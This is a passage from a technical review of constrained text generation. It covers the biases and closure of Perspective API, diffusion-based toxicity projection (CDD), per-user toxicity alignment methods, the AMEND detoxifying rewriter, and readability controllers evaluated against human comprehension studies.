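Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of texts of which half were toxic. Suppose a text scoring 0.7 in such a set had a 70% chance of being toxic. On a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, a similar comment with the same score would have about an 11% chance of being toxic. Many researchers nevertheless treated any text scoring above a fixed threshold, such as 0.7, as toxic.

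The labels have problems too. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion, but its instructions to annotators accepted either criterion alone. It also didn't document who the annotators were, so outsiders can measure the scorer's biases but can't trace them to particular annotators or instructions.

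Perspective also scores each text without its context, such as who is speaking to whom. It uses only the first 501 characters, so abuse later in a long answer wouldn't affect the score.

### Bias against minority groups

In early tests, Jigsaw itself found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because they named an identity. According to Hartmann and colleagues, later researchers found that Perspective flags African American English and reclaimed slurs too often and misses hate speech that takes background knowledge to recognise. It also rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

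Language models can inherit these errors. Welbl et al. (2021) and Xu et al. (2021) found that making language models less toxic also made them worse at handling text about minority groups or in their dialects. One cause is that when developers remove everything a biased scorer flags from the training data, the model sees less of the language these groups use. A limit during generation could do similar damage by steering the model away from a harmless sentence about a gay man.

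A 2024 study found that Perspective similarly mislabels counterspeech, which argues against hate, as hateful. Hartmann and colleagues also point out that developers often use Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to grade the finished model, so the grading can't detect what the filter wrongly removed. These findings concern the scorers and don't measure how much a current language model loses when a developer uses one to steer it.

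### The closure of Perspective API

Jigsaw will end its Perspective service after 31 December 2026 and will not provide direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

Of the papers in the review, 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussions and 29 to filter training data. Perspective also supplied the scores for RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of sentence openings for testing whether a model continues them with toxic text.

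Even before the closure, the same Perspective threshold could give different results over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering its versions. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) warns that mixing old and new scores makes it impossible to compare methods fairly.

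After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to check whether a new text meets a limit such as "at most 0.5 on Perspective". Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so developers can still compare other scorers with it. If Perspective scored 8% of an archived collection above 0.5, a developer can look for the threshold at which a new scorer also flags 8%. This keeps the share of flagged texts the same, but the new scorer may flag different ones.

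The replacements also have weaknesses. Detoxify, an open-source scorer, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's moderation service is also free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma use the definition of harm in their prompt, so whoever writes the prompt decides what counts as harmful.

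### Writing the whole text at once

A text-diffusion model works on the whole text at once, which avoids having to score unfinished sentences. In training, it learns to restore hidden tokens in texts. To write, it starts with every position hidden and fills them in over many steps. At each step it produces a probability distribution over tokens for every position, and taking the most likely token at each gives a rough draft of the complete text.

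Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, use these drafts to enforce a toxicity limit. Their method, CDD, scores the draft as the model writes. If the draft is too toxic, CDD replaces the model's distributions x′ with the nearest distributions y whose draft meets the limit:

> choose y to minimise D(x′ ‖ y)
>
> subject to T(most likely text under y) ≤ τ

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Mathematicians call this step a projection.

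Suppose the model is writing "My ___ plays the drums at night". It gives "idiot" a probability of 0.6 and "neighbour" 0.4, and only "idiot" breaks the limit. The nearest acceptable distribution gives "neighbour" just over 0.5, and its divergence from the model's original distribution is about 0.02. If the model had given "idiot" 0.95, the divergence would be about 0.49. When CDD can fix a text in several places, it therefore tends to change the words the model was least certain about.

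A text has many positions and tens of thousands of possible tokens for each, so CDD can't try every combination. It needs a gradient, which shows how to change each probability to lower the toxicity score. Neither a human reader nor an online service that returns only a number can supply one, so Cardei and colleagues trained a stand-in scorer. They trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, to classify comments from a public Jigsaw dataset as toxic or non-toxic.

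Another difficulty is that choosing the most likely token makes the gradient zero. Raising the probability of "neighbour" from 0.40 to 0.45, for example, leaves the draft unchanged, so its score doesn't change. CDD instead gives the scorer a blend of the possible words, weighted by their probabilities, with some random noise, so a small change in probability produces a small change in the score.

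To find the nearest acceptable distributions, CDD minimises

> D(x′ ‖ y) + λ · v + (μ/2) · v²

where v is the amount by which the toxicity score exceeds τ, or zero if it doesn't. After a few adjustments to y, CDD raises λ by μ · v and increases μ up to a maximum. Suppose the limit is 0.25 and the draft scores 0.65, so v = 0.4. With λ = 0 and μ = 1, the penalty is 0.08. If the score hasn't changed by the next round, λ is 0.4, and if μ has doubled, the penalty is 0.32. The pressure grows until the draft meets the limit.

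Safe RLHF adjusts λ over a whole training run, and LARA calculates one value that keeps the average within its limit. CDD adjusts λ separately for each text, which makes a per-answer limit possible.

### Zero violations, at a price

Cardei and colleagues tested CDD on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, all with toxicity scores above 0.5. They added CDD to MDLM, a diffusion model with 110 million parameters, and compared it with two older ways of steering GPT-2. PPLM adjusts the model's internal state at each token to make the text less toxic. FUDGE predicts from the unfinished text how toxic the finished text will be and adjusts the probabilities for the next token accordingly.

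The table includes two measures of quality, perplexity and coherence. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, in this case a larger version of GPT-2, predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting each token was, on average, as hard as choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Fluent text usually has a low perplexity. Another language model scored each text's coherence out of 100.

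| Method | Mean perplexity | Coherence | Over 0.25 | Over 0.50 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.8 | 42.7 | 33.2% | 21.6% | 13.1% |
| GPT-2 with PPLM | 46.4 | 18.9 | 16.1% | 8.4% | 4.0% |
| GPT-2 with FUDGE, strongest setting | 81.8 | 38.9 | 30.6% | 19.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 15.7 | 57.1 | 34.9% | 27.8% | 23.1% |
| MDLM | 46.7 | 20.0 | 32.1% | 23.2% | 17.2% |
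| CDD, limit 0.25 | 61.6 | 20.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CDD, limit 0.50 | 59.4 | 20.3 | – | 0% | 0% |
| CDD, limit 0.75 | 54.9 | 20.9 | – | – | 0% |

CDD met the limit every time. The strictest limit raised MDLM's mean perplexity by 32% and its median by 14%, so the increase was probably concentrated in a minority of texts. Coherence didn't fall, but MDLM's was already low, and GPT-2 and Llama produce much more coherent text.

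The comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, which is to have Llama try again whenever the stand-in scorer rejects its text. About 65% of Llama's texts already met the strictest limit. If every attempt had a 65% chance of passing, Llama would need about 1.5 attempts on average, and none of the accepted texts would break the limit either. Some prompts would need many more attempts than others, but in a separate speed test, CDD with the strictest limit took on average 24 times as long as Llama to write a text, which leaves time for many retries.

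The median text took about twice as long to generate with CDD as with MDLM alone, but the mean time was 87 times as long because a few drafts needed extensive correction. An operator would have to plan for these slow cases.

### Would readers also find no violations?

The count of zero comes from the same stand-in scorer that Cardei and colleagues use to define the toxicity limit, and they mention no second toxicity scorer for the text experiment. The result therefore shows that CDD can satisfy the scorer it works with, but not how many of the texts readers would find toxic.

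The number could be well above zero, because CDD searches for nearby text with a low score and may find toxic wording that scores low by mistake. The scorer was trained on yes-or-no labels, so lowering the limit from 0.75 to 0.25 requires a higher predicted probability that the text is harmless, but doesn't guarantee milder text. Detoxify wouldn't be a very independent check, since it was also trained on Jigsaw's data. Ratings from readers, including members of the groups whose speech these scorers misclassify, would be better evidence.

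Another experiment in the paper, in which CDD designed molecules under a limit on how difficult they would be to make in a laboratory, did use an independent scorer. CDD used a trained stand-in during generation, and a separate program then checked the molecules and found no violations at any of four thresholds. This shows that a stand-in can be good enough, but this one was trained on scores calculated by standard chemistry software, whereas no program can calculate the correct toxicity score of a sentence in the same way.

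*Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation* (Christopher, Cardei and colleagues, 2025) applies the same projection to other kinds of output. In a simulation of an object moving through a force field, its method broke no constraints, while a model that only received the requirements as an input failed to meet them. A computer can check a physical constraint directly, so zero violations means more there than it does for toxicity in text. The "non-toxic" generation in the paper refers to molecules.

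The mathematical guarantees don't settle the matter for text either, because they require the set of acceptable outputs to have a regular shape, and nobody has shown that the set of non-toxic sentences does. The practical evidence is stronger. The team tried 36 combinations of settings on 200 prompts, and every text met the limit as measured by the stand-in. Mean perplexity ranged from 54 to 126, and the main experiment used the settings with the lowest mean.

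It is also uncertain whether the results carry over to large models. The stand-in scorer was about twelve times the size of the model it controlled. Cardei and colleagues expect larger diffusion models to write better text under the same limits, which seems likely because most of the poor coherence came from MDLM. But a more capable model can produce hurtful text without crude words, and a classifier trained on online comments may not detect it. The experiment tested only continuations of about 100 tokens, not answers to users' questions.

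### A different target for each user

Even with an accurate scorer, someone has to decide whose idea of toxicity it should measure. *Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină et al., 2026) compares ways of adapting a model to each user's sensitivity without retraining it. It uses PRISM, a dataset in which identifiable participants rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100.

For each user, they estimate sensitivity to six categories scored by Perspective: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. The estimate is an average of the scores of the answers the user rated, with more weight on those the user disliked:

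> sensitivity = Σ d · T / Σ d, where d = 1 − rating/100

Suppose Ana gives a rating of 10 to an answer with an insult score of 0.4, and a rating of 80 to one with a score of 0.05. Her sensitivity to insults is (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.05) / 1.1, or about 0.34. Ben sees answers with scores of 0.4 and 0.3 and gives both a rating of 90. His sensitivity is 0.35, slightly higher than Ana's, even though he didn't mind the insults. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that a profile may reflect the toxic content a user happened to see.

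The experiment sets a target instead of a limit. For each prompt, the alignment error is the average difference between the new answer's scores and those of the user's favourite answer across the six categories. If the favourite scored 0.10 for profanity, new answers scoring 0.02 and 0.18 have the same error in that category, although a limit of 0.10 would penalise only the second.

All seven methods reduced the error of Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters. The test used 200 prompts and ran three times.

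| Stage | Method | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Before | URIAL: adds a safety instruction and three examples for the user's most sensitive category | 47.4% |
| Before | PBPO: another model rewrites the prompt to suit the user's profile | 28.4% |
| During | PCAA: shifts the model's internal state towards answers people prefer, with an adjustment for the user | 34.6% |
| During | CGD: lowers the scores of candidate tokens that would raise toxicity in the user's sensitive categories | 33.6% |
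| During | EADS: compares a polite and a toxic version of the model at each token and favours the polite one | 28.9% |
| After | CRR-L1: writes eight answers and keeps the one closest to the user's target | 31.2% |
| After | CRR-M: does the same but allows for correlations between categories | 28.5% |

Most of these differences are too small to rank the methods. At the same strength, EADS reduced the error by 29% in the main test but by only 2% on one set of prompts used to choose its settings. URIAL's lead looks more reliable.

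However, URIAL barely personalised its answers. Diaconescu and colleagues checked whether each method reduced toxicity most in the categories to which each user was most sensitive. URIAL, PBPO and EADS did little better than chance, so their gains came largely from making answers less toxic for everyone. PCAA, CGD and both versions of CRR matched users' profiles more closely.

A bachelor's thesis by one of the same researchers, *Personalized Pre-Decoding Alignment for Training-Free Toxicity Reduction* (Florea, 2026), supports this. Florea tested both prompt-based methods on other samples from PRISM. On Llama, URIAL reduced the error by 51%, and its general safety instruction alone reduced it by 41%. The remaining ten percentage points may not all come from personalisation, since any good examples might have helped. PBPO reduced the error by 24% with the right user's profile and by 23% with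 somebody else's.

If a provider wanted actual limits for each user, the safest design would let a personal limit tighten the general one but never loosen it. Diaconescu and colleagues likewise recommend personalising only within broader safety limits, because permissive settings could help people generate abuse. Strict settings, however, may suppress dialect and reclaimed language.

### What personal targets cost

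Florea also measured how well the models still answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

| Model | Unmodified | With URIAL | With PBPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.6% | 29.7% | 36.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.4% | 70.4% | 42.2% |

Guessing would score about 25%, so Llama showed little usable knowledge on this test with URIAL. Neither method suits such questions, because URIAL puts examples about offensive language before them and PBPO can change wording that the right answer depends on. A provider could avoid much of the damage by not applying these methods to harmless questions, but would need a reliable way to recognise them. URIAL lowered Qwen's score by only two points while reducing the alignment error by 31%, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the model.

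PBPO can also change what the user meant. In Florea's tests, it rewrote the prompt "Gay people shouldn't get married" as a statement that marriage should be open to everyone, so the model responded to the opposite opinion.

Perplexity gives a more favourable picture. Both prompt-based methods lowered it on both models, and on Llama URIAL reduced it from 42.5 to 4.3. Llama's original figure varied greatly between samples, which suggests that a few strange answers inflated it. A low value can also mean that answers are predictable, so it doesn't show that readers would like them better. (These figures aren't comparable with those for CDD, which come from a different test.)

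The main danger for methods that act during generation is steering too strongly. When Diaconescu and colleagues raised CGD's strength from 10,000 to 15,000, perplexity rose from 2.6 to 7.5 and the error reduction fell from 34% to 27%. At 30,000, perplexity reached 11.7 with no further gain. In the main comparison, EADS had the best fluency and kept the most knowledge, but was among the weakest at reducing the error.

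Steering by the scorer can also change which facts the model mentions, not just how politely it states them. When asked whether Islam is a peaceful religion, the unmodified model emphasised conquest and violence. With CGD, it wrote about compassion and tolerance, which was closer to the answer this user had preferred, and the overall error fell by 94.5%.

The benefits also varied between groups of users. URIAL worked well for white and mixed-race users, while CGD greatly reduced the error for Asian and Hispanic users. PBPO increased the error for mixed-race users. Some groups were small. Both the profiles and the results also depend on Perspective, so its biases could account for part of the pattern. Once Perspective closes, other researchers won't be able to check this by scoring new answers in the same way.

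## Minimum scores for meaning and readability: two rewriting systems of 2026

Making a text less toxic can change its meaning. PBPO, for example, turned a user's objection to gay marriage into support for it. Two rewriting systems from autumn 2026 guard against such changes by requiring a minimum score for preserved meaning. AMEND removes abuse from sentences, while a controller from Tampere University adjusts passages to a chosen reading level. Both score a language model's drafts and prompt it for revisions, without changing the model itself.

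### AMEND: why a weighted sum can choose the wrong sentence

Suppose a forum wants to offer users a civil version of an abusive comment before they post it. A good rewrite should be harmless and fluent, and keep the point of the original. Wang (2026), in *AMEND*, points out that a weighted sum of scores for these qualities can favour a harmless, fluent sentence on another subject, because the first two scores make up for the lost meaning.

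AMEND therefore discards any rewrite that scores below 0.72 for preserved meaning (S) or below 0.70 for fluency (F). It ranks the rest by

> 0.55 · (1 − T) + 0.30 · S + 0.15 · F

where T is toxicity and all three scores run from 0 to 1.

For example, a user writes "The idiots in the planning office have lost my form again", and the model offers two rewrites. The scores are invented.

| Rewrite | T | S | F | Weighted sum |
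|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The clowns in the planning office have lost my form again" | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| "The planning office opens at nine" | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

Ranking by the weighted sum alone would put the sentence about opening hours first. AMEND rejects it because its meaning score, 0.15, is below the minimum, and keeps the other sentence, which is still rude. It then prompts the model to repair the word "clowns". If the model returns "The planning office has lost my form again", with T = 0.03, S = 0.92 and F = 1.00, the total rises to 0.96.

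The weights already prevent many such mistakes. In this example, the rude rewrite would win the weighted sum if its toxicity were below about 0.43, so a rewrite that completely changes the subject wins only when every faithful one is still fairly toxic. Partial losses of meaning are probably the greater danger. If two rewrites are equally fluent, one that scores 0.4 lower for meaning still wins if its toxicity is 0.22 lower.

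### Which score to maximise and which to limit

Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness and limits harm. AMEND instead gives low toxicity the largest weight in the objective and uses limits to protect the quality of the text. Meaning and fluency also count in the ranking, so a rewrite can improve its ranking by exceeding the minimum scores for them.

This choice can change the result. Suppose the model offers three equally fluent rewrites:

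| Rewrite | T | S |
|---|---|---|
| Light edit | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Civil paraphrase | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Vague summary | 0.00 | 0.40 |

A system that maximised meaning with toxicity limited to 0.2 would choose the light edit, which is nearly as toxic as the limit allows. AMEND would choose the civil paraphrase, which is less toxic but preserves less of the meaning.

A minimum score for preserving meaning makes sense when a forum publishes the rewrite under the user's name, because the user shouldn't appear to hold an opinion they never expressed. A chatbot that answers a question has no original statement to preserve, so a limit on toxicity makes more sense there.

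A system with a toxicity limit can decline to publish anything if no draft meets the limit, whereas AMEND keeps the text it already had if no rewrite meets its limits. At the start, that text is the abusive original. AMEND stops early if it reaches a toxicity target, but it can also stop without reaching it, so a forum would need to apply a separate toxicity limit before publishing the result.

### How well AMEND works

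One language model writes all the drafts, following three sets of instructions. The "minimal editor" replaces only the offensive words, the "tone rewriter" turns hostility into firm but civil language, and the "semantic paraphraser" may restructure the whole sentence. The same model then scores toxicity, meaning and fluency in separate requests, which don't identify the instructions that produced the draft. The instructions for scoring meaning mention names, facts, negation and the writer's intention.

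Hiding the instructions may reduce one source of bias, but the writer and the scorer still share any gaps in the model's knowledge, so both could miss an insult that the model doesn't recognise. Such gaps are more likely because Wang used a small, 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5.

The test sentences came from ParaDetox, a collection of more than 10,000 toxic English sentences with civil versions written by people. Wang selected sentences containing a word from a list of harmful terms, then used 100 to compare the parts of the system and another 100 for a final test. The joint score in the table multiplies three numbers for each rewrite: 1 if it contains no listed words or 0 if it does, its word overlap with the human version, and a score from a simple check of punctuation, spacing and deletion marks.

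| Method | Free of listed words | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| *First 100 sentences* | | |
| Masking listed words | 100% | 0.28 |
| Minimal editor alone | 58.7% | 0.46 |
| Semantic paraphraser alone | 69.7% | 0.51 |
| Tone rewriter alone | 75.3% | 0.54 |
| AMEND, one round | 80.0% | 0.59 |
| AMEND, up to three rounds | 81.0% | 0.60 |
| *Final 100 sentences* | | |
| Masking listed words | 100% | 0.28 |
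| AMEND, up to three rounds | 81.7% | 0.61 |
| AMEND Lite | 87.7% | 0.66 |

Choosing among three kinds of rewrite worked better than using any one of them. The minimal editor supplied 57% of the chosen rewrites and the paraphraser only 7%. Further rounds added just 0.006 to the joint score, which could be chance. In one case, toxicity rose from 0.08 after the first round to 0.78 after the second.

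AMEND Lite, the final version, therefore allows only one repair round. It accepts a repair only if the new text meets both limits and is less toxic, or is equally toxic but has fewer offensive phrases. In the paired test it made 28% fewer requests to the model than the three-round version, but the reduction would have been about 6% if it had not reused earlier scores. It took an average of 38 seconds per sentence on the test computer, which is slow for a live forum.

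The experiments don't test the argument for limits. They include no version that picks from the same drafts by weighted sum, so it isn't clear how often the two limits changed the choice or improved it. This comparison would have taken little extra work, because the system already had the necessary scores.

Wang also reports no human ratings. Wang used the same list of harmful terms to select the sentences and to grade the rewrites, so contempt expressed in ordinary words counted as clean. Even by this measure, about 12% of AMEND Lite's rewrites contained a listed word. The results are fairly convincing evidence that several drafts are better than one, but readers might disagree about which rewrites are civil or faithful.

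### Turning reading level into a number

The Tampere controller scores readability with formulas, which have a much longer history than language-model scorers. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs. *Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation* (2025) gives it as

> grade = 0.39 · (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 · (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

"The committee postponed the implementation of the regulation" has eight words and eighteen syllables. Its grade is 0.39 · 8 + 11.8 · 2.25 − 15.59, or about 14.1, which is university level. "The committee delayed the new rule" has six words and nine syllables, and its grade is about 4.5.

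The formula works less well with short, rare words. "The writ is moot" has a grade of −2.2, while "The banana is yellow" has a grade of 6.6. Word order doesn't affect the grade, so a scrambled sentence gets the same grade as the original.

*A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) measures readability by averaging the grades from four formulas: Flesch–Kincaid, the Automated Readability Index, Coleman–Liau and Gunning Fog. Each combines sentence length with some measure of word length. The target range for the average grade rises from 6–8 at level 1 to 14–20 at level 5.

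They chose the average because the four formulas' grades often can't all fall within a narrow range at once. But averaging lets high grades offset low ones, much as a limit on average harm lets safe answers offset harmful ones. For example, grades of 8, 9, 13 and 14 average 11, the centre of level 3, although none of them is within that level's range of 10–12.

### The controller's loop

The controller starts with an existing passage and a target level. If the passage's grade is outside the range, ordinary program code decides whether to change words, sentence structure or both, and asks the language model for replacements. The code then recalculates the grade and checks that the new version has kept enough of the source's content:

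> content score = 0.45 · names kept + 0.35 · numbers kept + 0.20 · keywords kept

Each term is the share of the source's names (people, places and other entities), numbers or main keywords that still appears after editing. The controller accepts an edit only if this score is at least 0.72 (0.85 for some small edits) and the grade has reached the target range or moved closer to its centre. It stops once a passage is within the range, or after five rounds. AMEND also has a threshold of 0.72, but it is unrelated, since it applies to a model's judgement of meaning.

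The controller stops at the first feasible passage it finds, even if a further edit would make the passage clearer or more pleasant to read, so it does not maximise quality. The procedure suits a publisher that needs a record of why each text passed, because anyone can recalculate the grade and content score from the stored text.

The content check is fairly lenient. A passage that kept all its names and keywords but lost four of its five numbers would score exactly 0.72 and pass. One that lost every keyword and nothing else would score 0.80. The passages in the experiment averaged 0.92 to 0.93, so losses of this size weren't typical.

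Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a more serious weakness. The check detects missing content but not altered content, so an edit that changed "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent" would keep the number and could still pass.

### Hit rates and cost

The comparison used four commercial models. In the baseline, three wrote new passages of about 300 or 600 words from a prompt that specified the level. For the controller, three adapted existing passages. Only gpt-5-mini and grok-4.1-fast were used in both.

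| Model | In range with one prompt | In range with the controller | Tokens used per accepted passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 31.6% | 92.5% | 19,605 |
| grok-4.1-fast | 21.1% | 98.8% | 15,949 |
| gemini-3-flash | 31.6% | – | – |
| deepseek-v3.2 | – | 95.0% | 8,754 |

The baseline results cover 38 passages per model and the controller results 80. Adapting a passage may be easier than writing one, so the loop may not account for the whole difference. A fairer test would run the controller and a single prompt on the same passages with the same models. Still, the difference is so large, and so similar for the two shared models, that the loop very probably accounts for much of it.

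Repeating the baseline prompt would probably have helped less, because the models' errors at each level were in a consistent direction. Their passages were about 2 to 3 grades too easy at the two easiest levels, about 6 grades too hard at level 3, and about 9 to 12 grades too hard at levels 4 and 5. The models could evidently make text easier or harder, but they went too far both ways. The controller can use a calculated grade to determine which way to correct the text.

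The controller needed fewer than two editing rounds on average. It was least accurate at the extremes. At level 1, the passages remained on average 0.7 to 1.0 grades above the centre of the range, close to its upper edge, so the controller was less reliable at the level that weak readers need most. The token counts include every request made for a passage. A 600-word passage contains roughly 800 tokens, so every model used more than ten times as many tokens as the finished text contained.

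The controller edits a passage until the average grade is within the range, and the passage then counts as a success in the experiment if the same average is within the range. Zhou and colleagues call the result "close to tautological" as a claim about how hard the texts are to read.

### Do the formulas measure comprehension?

Many readability formulas are based on comprehension tests. Their inventors tested how well people understood a set of texts and chose the coefficients that best predicted the results. But a writer who uses short words often explains things simply in other ways too, whereas a program can shorten the words without making the explanation any simpler. A formula that predicts comprehension of ordinary texts may therefore fail on texts edited to improve their scores.

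The formulas can also rank the same texts differently. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) compares biomedical texts simplified by people and by two language models. The Dale–Chall formula, which uses a list of familiar words, gives the human texts a mean grade of 9.4 and the models' texts 12.3 and 12.4. Flesch–Kincaid gives the human texts 12.7 and the models' texts 11.5 and 11.8. If the mean grade were limited to 12, only the human texts would pass under Dale–Chall, and only the models' texts under Flesch–Kincaid.

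The formulas predict people's readability ratings unevenly. *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (Cardon and Doğruöz, 2025) finds that readability measures generally correlate poorly with human judgement of simplified English. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compared scorers with readability labels in five datasets, using a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The controller's four formulas scored between 0.07 and 0.30 on summaries of scientific papers, and between 0.54 and 0.58 on explanations written by people. Counting difficult words did better overall than any of the formulas.

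Language models used as judges did better still, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.73. Belem and colleagues also examined the reasons people gave for their ratings. Wording was the most common reason, but people also mentioned examples, analogies and the school level at which a topic is taught, none of which the formulas measure.

People who rate a text can misjudge how easily they or others will read it. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 638 adults reading news articles. Each paragraph had an original version and one simplified by experienced language teachers. The researchers tested whether the change in a readability formula's score between versions predicted the change in reading ease, which they measured by how long readers looked at words, how many words they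 skipped and how often they looked back.

This is close to the question that matters for the controller, because it compares two versions of the same content. The formulas tested, which included all four of the controller's, generally predicted reading ease poorly. So did the language models, although they did better with ratings. The best predictor overall was surprisal, which measures how unexpected each word is in its context. A word has a surprisal of 1 bit if a language model gives it a probability of 1 in 2, and 5 bits if the probability is 1 in 32.

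A developer could replace the average grade with a limit on mean surprisal, but that limit would need its own test. The eye-tracking study covered simplifications written by teachers, and a program that searched for low surprisal might produce repetitive text instead of clear explanations. Readers may also find a text easy to read without understanding it.

### What readers understood

Randomised trials that test comprehension directly have had mixed results. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) gave each of 334 adults one of three descriptions of the same medical study, then asked them fourteen questions without letting them look back at the text.

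| Form | Words | Flesch–Kincaid grade | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 7,080 | 10.7 | 65.7% |
| Medium | 3,941 | 6.0 | 79.3% |
| Short | 1,376 | 5.3 | 69.3% |

Readers understood the medium form best, even though the short form had the lowest reading grade level. Comprehension didn't differ significantly between the short and long forms. More readers of the short form wanted additional information about the study's procedures, so it may have left out too much.

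The forms also differed in length, layout and content, so the trial can't isolate the effect of reading level, but it shows the risk of relying on a grade alone. Both the medium and short forms would meet a limit of grade 6, and a system that minimised the grade would choose the short one.

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger trial of rewriting by a language model, with 4,563 adults and 31 texts on subjects including medicine, law and finance. Participants answered 44.3% of questions correctly with the original texts and 48.2% with the simplified versions. For biomedical texts the gain was 14.6 percentage points.

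This is good evidence that automatic simplification can help, particularly with technical language, although the average gain was small. The simplified texts also made readers more confident and made the task feel easier, even in subjects where comprehension barely improved. Users' ratings of a text's clarity could therefore overstate how much they learned from it.

The Google team had a language model rate readability from 1 to 10, because they had found that changes in the Flesch–Kincaid grade correlated only weakly with people's ratings. The trial therefore doesn't support readability formulas themselves.

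### Checking individual claims

The Google team's meaning check was also more thorough than the controller's. A language model split the original into claims, looked for each one in the rewrite, and listed anything the rewrite had added. This check could catch the change from "increased" to "decreased", though the model might still miss it.

Different errors had different weights. Losing a detail counted 1, losing a whole claim counted 2, and making a claim false counted 4. The team divided the total by 10 to give an error score, and rated each candidate prompt for the simplification model by

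> mean readability − mean error score

There was no minimum for accuracy. Each claim that a rewrite made false lowered its score by 0.4, so one extra point of readability outweighed two false claims. The researchers chose the final prompt by hand from the best performers among the 824 versions tried in the search, which gave them a chance to reject a prompt that produced readable but inaccurate rewrites. A system without such a review would be safer with a separate limit on false claims.

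Guidroz and colleagues report that some questions had fewer correct answers after simplification. They couldn't tell whether this was due to chance or distorted content. A developer simplifying consent forms or legal notices would need to find out, because one false statement in those texts can matter more than a general improvement in clarity.

### Training models to write plainly

Another approach trains the model to write at the right level from the start, instead of correcting its drafts. *Right at My Level* (2026), for example, presents Re-RIGHT, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards suitable vocabulary, preserved meaning and coherence. The vocabulary score is the share of content words at or below the reader's level, and the reward is the improvement over the original text.

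For example, if 12 of 20 content words are easy enough in the original and 18 of 20 are in the rewrite, the reward is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. A model could get a reward of 0.4 just by deleting the eight hard words, so it also needs a reward for preserving meaning.

Related methods simplify text for language learners. *Aligning Sentence Simplification with ESL Learner's Proficiency for Language Acquisition* (2025) trains a model on complex English sentences without a simplified version of each one. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts advanced Russian texts for learners at the three lowest levels of the European language scale, A1 to B1. It works on fragments of about 24 words, so it doesn't test whether a long document stays coherent.

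### Readability and toxicity together

A public information service might need to limit toxicity and reading level in the same text. *PG-CE* (Zhuang and Sun, 2025) handles both with one method, but in separate experiments. A specially trained model first identifies the kind of request and writes instructions about tone, focus and things to avoid. A language model then uses these instructions to write the answer. The "constraints" are therefore written advice, with no numerical threshold that a text must meet.

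The method reduced the estimated probability of a toxic continuation from 15% to 7% for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, on prompts likely to provoke abuse. In the readability experiment, a Llama 2 model summarised news articles for different audiences. The summaries' Flesch Reading Ease score, where higher means easier, rose from 53.6 to 79.6, while their overlap with the reference summaries fell from 34.6 to about 25. Some of this drop is natural, because a summary for a child should use different words from one for newspaper readers, but it could also reflect missing content.

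Neither experiment required a text to meet both targets. The targets could conflict when a simple explanation has to mention an insult, for instance to tell a child why it is hurtful. Replacing the insult with a vague description might pass a toxicity check but leave the child unsure which word to avoid.

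## Cultural sensitivity as a limit that depends on the audience

A word that suits an adult may be wrong for a child, and advice that is polite in one country can offend in another. A green hat is an ordinary gift in most places, but in China it is offensive because it suggests that the recipient's partner is unfaithful. A text that recommends one as a present should therefore score differently for different audiences, so the cultural sensitivity score K(y, a) depends on both the text y and the audience a.

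If the program knows who will read the text, it only has to meet that audience's limit, and it can write a different text for another audience. But a public notice has many kinds of reader, and chatbot users often don't say where they live. One text then has to suit several audiences, and someone must decide how to combine their cultural sensitivity scores.

### The average audience or the worst-served one

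Suppose a text scores 0.95 with one audience and 0.55 with another, and the limit is 0.7. The average is 0.75, so the text passes. If the limit applies to the lowest score instead, the text fails. The two rules are:

> average rule: Σ w(a) · K(y, a) ≥ τ
>
> worst-case rule: min K(y, a) ≥ τ

The weights w(a) add up to 1 and usually reflect each audience's share of the readers. The worst-case rule amounts to a separate limit for every audience.

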